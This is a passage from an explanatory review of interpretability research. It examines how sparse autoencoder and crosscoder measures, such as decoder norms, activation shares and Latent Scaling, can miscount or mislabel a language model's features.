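A penalty of 0.1 on activation vectors that are ten times as long therefore acts like a penalty of 0.01. In the sparse parity experiment, the count levelled off at one of these penalties and kept growing at the other. So two networks could get different values of $F$ only because one has larger activations. Rescaling the vectors to a common average length before training the SAEs would remove this problem, but the paper does not mention doing so.

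This could affect the paper's main application of $F$, the study of adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers on inputs altered to fool them and used the same SAE penalty of 0.1 throughout. $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. The pattern held across several architectures, so a difference in scale may not explain all of it. But adversarial training could change the size of a network's activations as well as its features, and the results don't separate these effects.

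The Frobenius measure fell after adversarial training in Elimadi's later toy models, but this doesn't settle the question either. Those models were far smaller and reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying images, so both sets of results could be right.

### Compiled transformers

A better check would compare $F$ with something that comes from neither the weights nor the SAE. Bereska and colleagues came closest to this with Tracr, a tool that compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. They used one program that reverses short sequences and another that sorts them.

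The compiled model for reversal has a 45-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained a matrix to compress it into fewer dimensions while preserving the model's outputs, and then trained SAEs with 100 slots on the compressed activity. They also trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks. In both kinds of model, $F$ settled at about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

At 45 dimensions, 12 features amount to about 0.3 per dimension. Compressing the model raised this ratio until it reached 1. Further compression reduced $F$ along with the number of dimensions instead of producing superposition, and the model's performance declined and then collapsed.

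The model's performance is independent evidence that $F$ can be read as a number of dimensions, at least in this case. According to $F$, reversal needs about 12 dimensions, and models with fewer started to fail. The researchers suggest in a footnote that $F$ may be meaningful as an absolute count in such constrained settings, although they otherwise recommend using it only for comparisons.

However, almost any measure of dimensionality, including one that doesn't use an SAE, should find about 12 if the activity varies in 12 independent directions. The paper does not compare $F$ with a simpler measure, such as the effective rank of the activation vectors. Bereska and colleagues had also hoped to validate $F$ across different levels of superposition, but the ratio never exceeded 1. The models did not use superposition, probably because the tasks use most of their features on most inputs. These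 results therefore don't test how well $F$ counts features when there are more features than dimensions, which a measure of superposition has to do.

They also followed $F$ while a small network learned to add numbers modulo 53. The network first memorized its training examples and later began to solve new ones, a sudden change known as grokking. $F$ dropped sharply at that point. Across 100 checkpoints, $F$ had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity that does not use an SAE. But the checkpoints came from a single training run, and neighboring ones have similar weights, so they provide much less evidence than 100 separate networks would.

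### Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues also computed $F$ across the layers of Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs. With columns of length 1, the Frobenius measure would be 64 features per dimension in every layer, so it couldn't show differences between them.

Of the two values that the paper gives for one MLP layer, 5,600 and 10,000, the larger fits better with the rest of the text. The text describes the layer as having 20 times as many effective features as dimensions, and 5,600 would be only 11 times as many. (The paper labels this layer MLP 1 and numbers the layers from 0, so it may be the second MLP layer rather than the first.)

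Most of the gap between the weight-based count and $F$ comes from rare features rather than inactive ones. Leaving out the 12,000 or so inactive features reduces the count from 32,768 to 21,000, a factor of about 1.6. Weighting the remaining features by their activation reduces it by a further factor of 2.1 if $F$ is 10,000, or 3.75 if $F$ is 5,600. Counting only the active features would therefore close only part of the gap.

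The sample contained 20,000 texts, each cut off after 512 characters, which is roughly 2.5 million tokens at about four characters per token. Some of the 12,000 inactive features may just activate rarely, and any that respond only to later parts of a document could not have activated.

Very rare features hardly affect $F$, which is an advantage. Suppose 5,600 features share the activation equally, and a larger sample reveals 10,000 more features that together have 0.1% of the activation. The number of live features nearly triples, from 5,600 to 15,600, but $F$ rises only to about 5,650. A researcher who uses $F$ can worry less about whether a silent feature is dead or very rare.

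Bereska and colleagues report that the count levelled off after about 20,000 samples, which is also the number of texts they used. If "samples" means texts, the curve ends about where the reported plateau begins, and a longer run would be needed to confirm the plateau.

MLP layers had the highest counts and attention outputs the lowest. The counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. The researchers compare this with studies of intrinsic dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's activity. Those studies found a single hump in the early to middle layers, which matches the early peak in the counts but not the second rise.

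The low counts for attention could also come partly from the SAEs. In a different language model, Wang and colleagues found that far more features died in SAEs trained on attention outputs than in those trained on the residual stream. $F$ can't be higher than the number of live features, so if an SAE loses most of its features because training goes badly, $F$ will be low even if the layer represents many. Leaving out dead features removes unused slots from the count, but the count still misses the features that those slots failed to learn.

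### Later work and a better reference

The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which has public peer review, and the paper's acknowledgments credit the reviewers with strengthening the statistics and theory. No other group seems to have published a replication of the toy-model comparison. The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues cites the paper but does not include $F$ among its measures of superposition or its seven notions of capacity.

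Shi and colleagues instead propose the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a decoder can read back to a chosen accuracy. The features must overlap, and one decoder has to recover all of them. The accuracy for feature $i$ is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error in reading } f_i}{\text{variance of } f_i} ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average.

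In one of their examples, two features share a single neuron with opposite signs, so the neuron's value is $f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently present with probability $p$, always at strength 1. A decoder with a ReLU reads both correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and it reads both as absent. Its accuracy is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

With $p = 0.05$, the decoder's accuracy is about 0.95. If the required accuracy is 0.9, its packing degree is 2. With $p = 0.4$, the accuracy is only 0.33 and the packing degree is 0. The accuracy of a purely linear decoder never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are.

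$F$ and the Frobenius measure don't reflect this distinction. An SAE with one column for each sign has two equal activation shares, so $F$ is 2 for any $p$. The toy model's columns have length 1, so its Frobenius measure is also 2. Both measures therefore equal 2 for the single neuron when $p = 0.4$, although you often can't tell from the neuron's value which of the two features are present.

The packing degree would be a useful reference for a new comparison of an SAE's weight norms and activation measures. Researchers can compute it in a toy model from the known strengths of the features, without relying on column lengths or an SAE. They could also use it to check whether the two kinds of measure are wrong in the same cases.

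### An experiment that would isolate dead features

The simplest test would reuse the original 100 SAEs. Researchers could compute the Frobenius measure, find the features that never activate, delete their columns and recompute the measure. Deleting these columns leaves the activations and reconstructions unchanged, so any change in the measure would come from dead features alone. If the measure remained far too low, dead features could not be the main reason for its failure.

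A fuller experiment would deliberately vary the number of dead features. *SynthSAEBench* is a suitable starting point because it provides the direction of every true feature and a record of when each is present. Unlike the features in the original toy models, its features differ in frequency, and some are correlated or occur only when a broader feature is present.

The benchmark has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. Its recommended SAEs have 4,096 dictionary columns, or about 5 per dimension even if none are dead. Testing for overcounting would require a dictionary with more columns than there are true features. With 32,768 columns of length 1, the Frobenius measure would be about 43. If half of those columns were dead, deleting them would lower the measure to about 21, but this would match the true number per dimension only if each remaining column represented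 a different true feature.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Add a constant vector to all the activation vectors and increase its size in steps. As Simon and colleagues found, a large mean kills many features, but a constant doesn't change the true features or their directions.
2. Train SAEs on each version of the data, both with and without subtracting the mean. Subtracting it should prevent most of these deaths.
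3. Use TopK SAEs to avoid the L1 penalty's shrinkage, and repeat the test with tied weights and an L1 penalty to see how much shrinkage adds.
4. Compute a sum of squares and an entropy-based count from the column norms, before and after deleting the dead features. Compute $F$ from the activations as well.
5. Compare the results with the known features, their frequencies and the packing degree.

The true features stay the same throughout, so an accurate measure of the network should not change with the size of the constant. If deleting the dead features makes the weight-based counts accurate, those features caused the error. If $F$ changes too, the deaths have affected what the surviving features learned, and ignoring the dead features is not enough to correct the count.

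## What happened when decoder norms were used to compare two models?

Researchers have also used decoder norms to find out what changes in a language model when its developers fine-tune it, for example to turn a base model that continues text into a chat model. They compare the two versions with a crosscoder, an SAE that trains on both models at once. For each feature, the crosscoder computes a single activation from both models' activation vectors:

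$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_i\right).$$

It then multiplies this activation by a separate decoder vector for each model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ or $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, to reconstruct that model's activity. Since both vectors share one activation, rescaling the activation changes both lengths by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio avoids the rescaling problem that makes norms hard to interpret in a single SAE.

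### Sorting features by relative norm

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used this ratio to sort features into shared and model-specific ones. If only the chat model has a feature, a base decoder vector would just add errors to the base reconstruction, so training should shrink it to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, write the relative decoder norm as a formula, which for the chat model is

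$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the chat model has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the base model has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it.

The crosscoder's loss adds the squared reconstruction errors for both models to an L1 penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

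Adding the two lengths in the penalty encourages model-specific features. Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 1 and 0.1. Removing the shorter one lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, removing the shorter one would lower it only from $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$ to 1.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. They called the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features do not appear when the penalty uses the joined length. The clusters therefore depend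 on the penalty as well as the models.

### A decoder vector that shrinks to zero

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to the chat model when it isn't. They call the first complete shrinkage.

Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. As in a single SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat contribution is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the base contribution is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The base decoder vector then has length zero, so $R_i$ is 1, even though the base model also represents the concept. Without the penalty, $R_i$ would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

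Partial shrinkage can also cause an error. If the concept had a strength of 0.4 in the base model, the contributions would be 0.7 and 0.1. Minder and colleagues label a feature "chat-only" if its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. (Their formula for the relative norm is slightly different, but the threshold is equivalent.) Here the base vector is a seventh as long, so they would label the feature "chat-only" even though the base model represents the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

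### One concept split between two features

The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns separate chat-only and base-only features for a concept that both models have. Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 in both models on six inputs, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on another two. The crosscoder can represent it with three features or with two, and in either case each decoder vector has length 1 or 0.

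| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate the shared feature | 6 | – |
| Inputs that activate the chat-only feature | 2 | 8 |
| Inputs that activate the base-only feature | 2 | 8 |
| L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | 6 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Total number of activations | 10 | 16 |

Both versions give the same reconstructions and the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the three-feature version. The two-feature version also uses one fewer dictionary slot. But the label "chat-only" is misleading for one of its features, because the base model also represents the concept on six of the eight inputs that activate the feature.

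Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features activated mainly in different contexts. The labels "chat-only" and "base-only" may be partly right for those features, since the two models could represent a concept in the same way but use it on different inputs.

### Testing the labels with Latent Scaling

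To check the labels, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which ignores the base decoder vector. It takes the feature's activations and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's actual activity:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_s \left\lVert \beta\,z_{i,s}\,d_i^{\text{chat}} - x_s^{\text{base}} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s$ runs over the inputs. The solution is

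$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}\,(d_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_s^{\text{base}})}{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_s z_{i,s}^2} .$$

The researchers fit $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's activity in the same way and calculate the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{\text{base}} / \beta_i^{\text{chat}}$. This ratio should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models.

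In the shrinkage example, the feature contributes 0.7 to the chat reconstruction. This contribution must be multiplied by 0.43 to match the base model's strength of 0.3, and by 1.43 to match the chat model's strength of 1, so $\nu$ is 0.3. In the splitting example, the base model has the concept on six of the eight inputs that activate the chat-only feature, so $\nu$ is 0.75.

To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues also fit the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activity and to what remains unexplained when they leave this feature out. The concept shows up in the unexplained part if the base decoder vector has shrunk, and in the reconstruction if another feature represents the concept instead.

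| Feature labelled chat-only | $\nu$ | Ratio for the unexplained part | Ratio for the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chat model has the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage example | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Splitting example, ignoring shrinkage | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Latent Scaling can give wrong results too. It tests for the concept only along the chat model's direction, so it could miss one that the base model represents in a different direction. An unrelated base feature with an overlapping direction can also raise $\beta_i^{\text{base}}$, although dividing by $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ is meant to account for such overlaps.

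### How many labels were wrong?

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, 3,176 features had decoder norms that marked them as chat-only. Of these, 2,132 (67.1%) failed the Latent Scaling test, with ratios above 0.6.

They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, which removes the pressure that shrinks decoder vectors. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because the two-feature version in the example uses 16 activations and the three-feature version uses only 10. With BatchTopK, only 134 features were labelled chat-only, and one of them failed the test.

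The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including one pair with a model fine-tuned for medicine (Meditron3) and one with a model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (Nemotron).

| Fine-tuned model | Labels with L1 | Failed | Labels with BatchTopK | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
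| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (Gemma 2 2B) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron (Qwen 1.5B) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders mislabelled about half or more of the features in every pair, but the exact rate depends on the cutoff. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, only 201 features had a ratio below 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.4 would have rejected at least 94% of the labels.

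*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had earlier trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the same two Gemma models, using an L1 penalty. When Minder and colleagues tested that crosscoder's 265 chat-only features, they again found signs of both errors, and the signs of shrinkage were even stronger than in their own crosscoder.

Failure rates with BatchTopK are low partly because few features get the chat-only label. Labeling by decoder norm also misses some features that seem specific to the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 features had a ratio below 0.2, but only 134 had decoder norms that qualified them as chat-only. At least 167 of the 301 were therefore nearly absent from the base model's activity but had base decoder vectors too long for the label.

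### Do the labels predict the chat model's behavior?

Minder and colleagues also tested the labels without relying on Latent Scaling. They took the base model's activation vectors, added the chat contributions of selected features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. Adding features that matter for chat behavior should reduce this difference more.

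The researchers ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse.

The L1 crosscoder had still learned the relevant features. When the researchers ranked its features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's top half. With all their features, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap near the start of a response. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty had made the norm an unreliable label, and that researchers could use activations to find many of the features they had missed by using the norm.

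### Later work

Papers from 2026 use BatchTopK to avoid the problem with L1, but they report limits to that solution. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model with a different architecture. Even among the 500 features most specific to Llama by norm, the average $R_i$ was 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen decoder vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

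They tested such features by steering: adding a feature's decoder vector to a model's activations and observing how the model's output changes. They used a separately trained linear map to translate each vector into the other model's space, and a language model judged how similar the effects on the two models were. Many of the features with the most extreme norms had nearly the same effect in both models. Decoder norms can therefore make a feature look specific to one model when it isn't, even with BatchTopK.

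Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some features for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. On synthetic data it found more of the model-specific concepts, but it usually also mislabelled more features. The design sets the relative norm of a reserved feature to exactly 0 or 1, so the norm is not evidence of which model has the concept.

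BatchTopK also favors shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), this makes crosscoders miss the small changes that come from fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves most of the dictionary for features that aren't shared, and adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activity.

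Kassem and colleagues still rank these features by relative norm, but they keep only the top three and check them by steering. In ten fine-tuned models, they found features that changed the behavior in question. This is a safer way to use the norm, because a wrong label only leads to an extra check.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another bias in L1 crosscoders. On models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific features activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers reproduced the higher frequency on synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 slots, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 slots. They conclude that features compete for the dictionary's limited slots. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, so a model-specific one has to activate more often to be worth a slot.

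### What carries over to an SAE on one model?

Problems similar to shrinkage and splitting also occur in a single SAE. An L1 penalty can remove a weak concept from the dictionary even though the network still represents it. A penalty weighted by decoder norm also does not discourage some duplicates, since two copies of a feature, each with half the activation, receive the same total penalty as one.

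A crosscoder feature can be active and still have a decoder vector of length zero for a model that carries the concept. The other model keeps the feature active, so researchers can use its activations to look for the concept. In a single SAE, by contrast, a feature with a decoder column of length zero contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and there is no second decoder vector to compare it with.

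Shrinkage makes a concept look absent from a model that has it, whereas a dead feature's column in a single SAE makes the feature look used when it isn't. Dead features can also be misleading in a crosscoder. Minder and colleagues started each feature with the same weights for both models, so a feature that never activated would keep an $R_i$ of about 0.5 and look shared. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 7.8% of features were dead after the first pass through the data, so they excluded dead features from their analyses.

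The relative norm also doesn't measure capacity. A feature whose two decoder vectors have length 0.1 has an $R_i$ of 0.5, and so does one whose vectors have length 5. The ratio is an imperfect guide even to which model has a feature, because it depends on the scale of each model's activations. If the chat model's activation vectors were twice as long as the base model's, a feature they shared equally could have an $R_i$ of 0.67. Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in Gemma.

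The two errors would affect a count of each model's features differently. Shrinkage would remove a concept from the base model's count even though the concept still takes up capacity in that model's layer. Splitting a concept that occurs on the same inputs in both models would not change either count, because each model would still have one column for it, but the crosscoder would use two slots instead of one. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes tracking decoder vectors to study how a network allocates capacity as it learns a series of tasks. With an L1 penalty, a vector could fall to zero because the network has dropped the feature or only because the feature has become weaker.

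Latent Scaling doesn't need a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied it to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model and to an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activation vectors. Both gave more chat-specific features than the BatchTopK crosscoder. The SAE trained on the difference closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and it did not use decoder norms to decide which model had a feature.

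## When do activation measures mislead?

Latent Scaling used activations to correct decoder norms, but activations can mislead too. They depend on the text researchers run through the model and on the SAE they train. Even an accurate activation doesn't show whether later layers use the feature. Weight norms share some of these problems, so a flaw in activation measures isn't always a reason to prefer weight norms.

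### Different text gives different counts

Suppose half of an SAE's 2,000 features activate only on medical text and the other half only on legal text, with all features equally active within their group. On medical text alone, half the dictionary looks dead and the effective feature count $F$ is 1,000. On a mix of the two, $F$ is 2,000 if each kind of text supplies half of the activation, but about 1,380 if medical text supplies 90%. The SAE is the same in all three cases, and a larger sample of medical text would not activate the legal features.

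The training text also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on activity from Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance than SAEs trained on broad text. The researchers attribute this to broadly trained SAEs using their limited number of features for common, generic patterns.

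Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar problem in 2025. The team had trained its public SAEs for Gemma chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the models' replies. Training on real conversations made the SAE features better at detecting harmful requests.

The question of how much a feature is used arguably has no answer until someone specifies the inputs. A hospital that wants to know which features its model uses should measure them on hospital text, and researchers comparing networks can run the same text through each. Data dependence is a more serious objection when the question is how much of the layer a feature takes up, because that share doesn't change with the text. Computing the share from an SAE's columns reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, because the columns come from training on particular text.

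### Different SAEs give different counts

As a dictionary grows, a general feature can split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". If the first feature activated on 2% of tokens, the two new ones might activate on 1% each. The number of live features rises and the firing frequencies fall, although the network has not changed. Checking that $F$ levels off as the dictionary grows, as in the sparse parity experiment, partly guards against this.

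L1 shrinkage lowers activations, which is a problem for anyone who compares their strength. In Bal's test, undoing the shrinkage raised activations by 22.5% on average. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm when a feature's activation exceeds 1. A feature with a true strength of 1.1 would read about 0.9 after shrinkage of that size, and the alarm would not go off. Researchers can avoid the bias by readjusting the activations after training, as Bal did, or by using a TopK SAE.

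The number of active features per input can also distort what each feature represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five true features, two of them present on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. They started an SAE from the five correct features, then trained it with an average of 1.8 active features instead of 2. The columns for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction.

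A larger toy model shows why training produces mixed features. It had 50 true features, with an average of 11 present in each input, but the SAE could use only 5 per input. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so the loss favored the wrong dictionary. Setting the limit too high also produced mixed features, although many of the others remained correct.

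Bal's results fit this pattern. The toy network represented 22 features, each present on 5% of inputs, so about 1.1 were present at a time on average. A TopK SAE with 4 active features recovered all 22, while SAEs with 13 recovered only about 11% of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B should have 200–250 active features per token, whereas most public SAEs have fewer than 100. They base this on how strongly the decoder columns line up with arbitrary inputs, which they consider a useful but imperfect guide. If they are right, many features in public SAEs respond to mixtures of concepts, so their activation shares don't measure the use of any single concept. Weight norms don't solve this, because the decoder columns are also mixed.

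### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is clearly present, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. For example, an SAE may have a feature that activates on words starting with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encodes its first letter.

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as orthogonal unit vectors $u$ and $v$. On the word "short", the activation vector is $u + v$, which an SAE can reconstruct in two ways.

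| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Column of the S feature | $u$ | $u$ |
| Column of the "short" feature | $v$ | $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activation of the S feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption uses one active feature instead of two and less total activation. An L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features therefore both favor it. The S feature can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder vector is $u - v$, which gives a pre-activation of 0 on "short" and 1 on other S words. Bereska and colleagues note that tied weights can prevent absorption. In this example, tying would make the S feature's encoder vector $u$, so the feature would also activate on "short".

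If 8% of tokens start with S and more specific features absorb a quarter of these cases, the S feature activates on only 6% of tokens. Its firing frequency then understates how often tokens start with S. According to Bal's summary of the research, changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't solve the problem.

The S feature's column still contains the right direction, so a researcher can measure how far the activation vector extends along it. This projection is $u \cdot (u + v) = 1$ on "short", the same as on other S words. In a layer with many overlapping features, however, the other features would also affect the projection. A safer check is to collect labelled examples of the concept and count how often the feature activates on them.

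### Features that are almost always active

Researchers usually call a feature dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens. A few dense features can account for a large share of total activation, which lowers $F$. For example, if 20 dense features have a third of all activation and 10,000 sparse ones have the rest, split equally within each group, $F$ is about 2,400. Without the dense features, it is 10,000.

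Whether to exclude dense features depends partly on whether they represent something in the network or are artefacts of SAE training. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest features tracked a token's position, with one more active later in the text and the other more active earlier. But the ten densest often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. The researchers suspected that these pairs were artefacts of failed optimization, with one feature canceling spurious activations of the other.

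In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense features by changing the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so one feature that activates on 40% of tokens costs the same as four that activate on 10% each. The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency $f$. One can write the new cost of a feature as

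$$f + \frac{f^2}{f_0},$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the single feature costs 2.0 and the four features cost 0.8 in total.

The new penalty removed most dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. When the researchers weighted each feature by its frequency, the remaining features also tended to be easier to interpret than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs. But the researchers were unsure whether removing dense features was a good idea. As the example shows, the penalty rewards splitting one dense feature into several less frequent ones, which might be no easier to understand.

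A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the team's post about the method. The reader argued that if the network has a group of directions that are nearly always active, breaking them up would move the SAE further from the network's real features, even if interpretability scores improved. The team replied that this was plausible.

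In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the network. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned new ones, but it learned very few. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

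They also found that some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. But they could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse ones.

Sun and colleagues also found that most of the densest features come in opposite pairs. Since feature activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a direction along which the model's activity can be positive or negative. So the pairs may not be the failure of optimization that Gao and colleagues suspected, though each pair uses two features for one direction.

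Even if the directions are real, the individual features may be partly arbitrary. According to the workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace (the space that the dense directions span) but different dense features within it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a possible reason involving the direction of greatest variance in a layer. Suppose the activity has size 1 in this direction. An SAE can reconstruct it with one aligned feature with an activation of 1, or with two features at 45° on either side, each with an activation of 0.71. The total activation is 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so an L1 penalty favors the first. TopK training doesn't favor the first as long as the SAE has active features to spare.

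The paper tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and training five of them from different starting points. Without the penalty, the SAEs shared an average of 6.4% of their 50 most important features. With the strongest penalty, they shared 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed. So without a penalty, the features with large activation shares can be quite different in two SAEs trained on the same network.

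These results suggest that dense activity is mostly a property of the network, but that the way an SAE divides it into features can be arbitrary. Researchers could report $F$ with and without dense features, and describe the dense ones by the number of directions they span.

Leaving out activation measures altogether would be a mistake. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a few dense features reconstruct the whole activation vector, while a huge number of others each detect one pair of words. If every feature counted equally, this SAE would look highly interpretable, but activation shares would show that the few dense features do nearly all of the reconstruction.

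### Why firing is not the same as mattering

A feature can have a large activation share but matter little to the model's computation, because an SAE learns only to reconstruct a layer's activity, and later layers may make little use of some of that activity. This is a reason to doubt Bereska and colleagues' argument that the L1 penalty makes activation shares reflect computational importance.

The difference is easiest to see for a small change. Let $y$ be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for a particular next token, and let $g$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to the activation vector. Ablating feature $i$ means setting its activation to zero, which removes $z_i d_i$ from the vector. Steering with strength $c$ adds $c\,d_i$. The resulting changes in the output are approximately

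$$\Delta y_{\text{ablate}} \approx -z_i\,(g \cdot d_i), \qquad \Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx c\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

Activation measures use $z_i$ and the decoder norm is the length of $d_i$, but neither shows whether $d_i$ points in a direction that affects the output. For example, ablating a feature with an activation of 10 and $g \cdot d_i = 0.01$ changes the output by 0.1, while ablating one with an activation of only 1 and $g \cdot d_i = 0.5$ changes it by 0.5.

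The second formula doesn't contain $z_i$, so steering with a feature's decoder vector can change the output even if the feature never activates. Ablating such a feature has no effect.

Sun and colleagues found active features with little direct influence on a model's predictions. A matrix turns a language model's final activation vector into token scores. Some directions barely affect these scores, even though they contain a substantial part of the vector's length. In the SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of the dense features had encoder vectors with a noticeable component in those directions.

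The researchers removed activity along some of these features and measured the change in how spread out the model's predictions were. One pair had a large effect, mostly through a later step that rescales the whole vector, while other features had a negligible effect. Those features could still matter in ways the test didn't measure, but a high firing frequency didn't guarantee a large effect on the spread of predictions.

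### A causal audit of matched features

In a single-author preprint with small samples, Bal used the same toy network, with 32 true features and 8 neurons, to test individual features by ablation and steering. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activity, each with 128 slots. The good one had 4 active features per input, and the deliberately degraded one had 13.

For each of the 22 true features that the network represents well, Bal chose the learned feature whose decoder column had the highest cosine similarity with it, ignoring the sign. Each pair then went through two tests:

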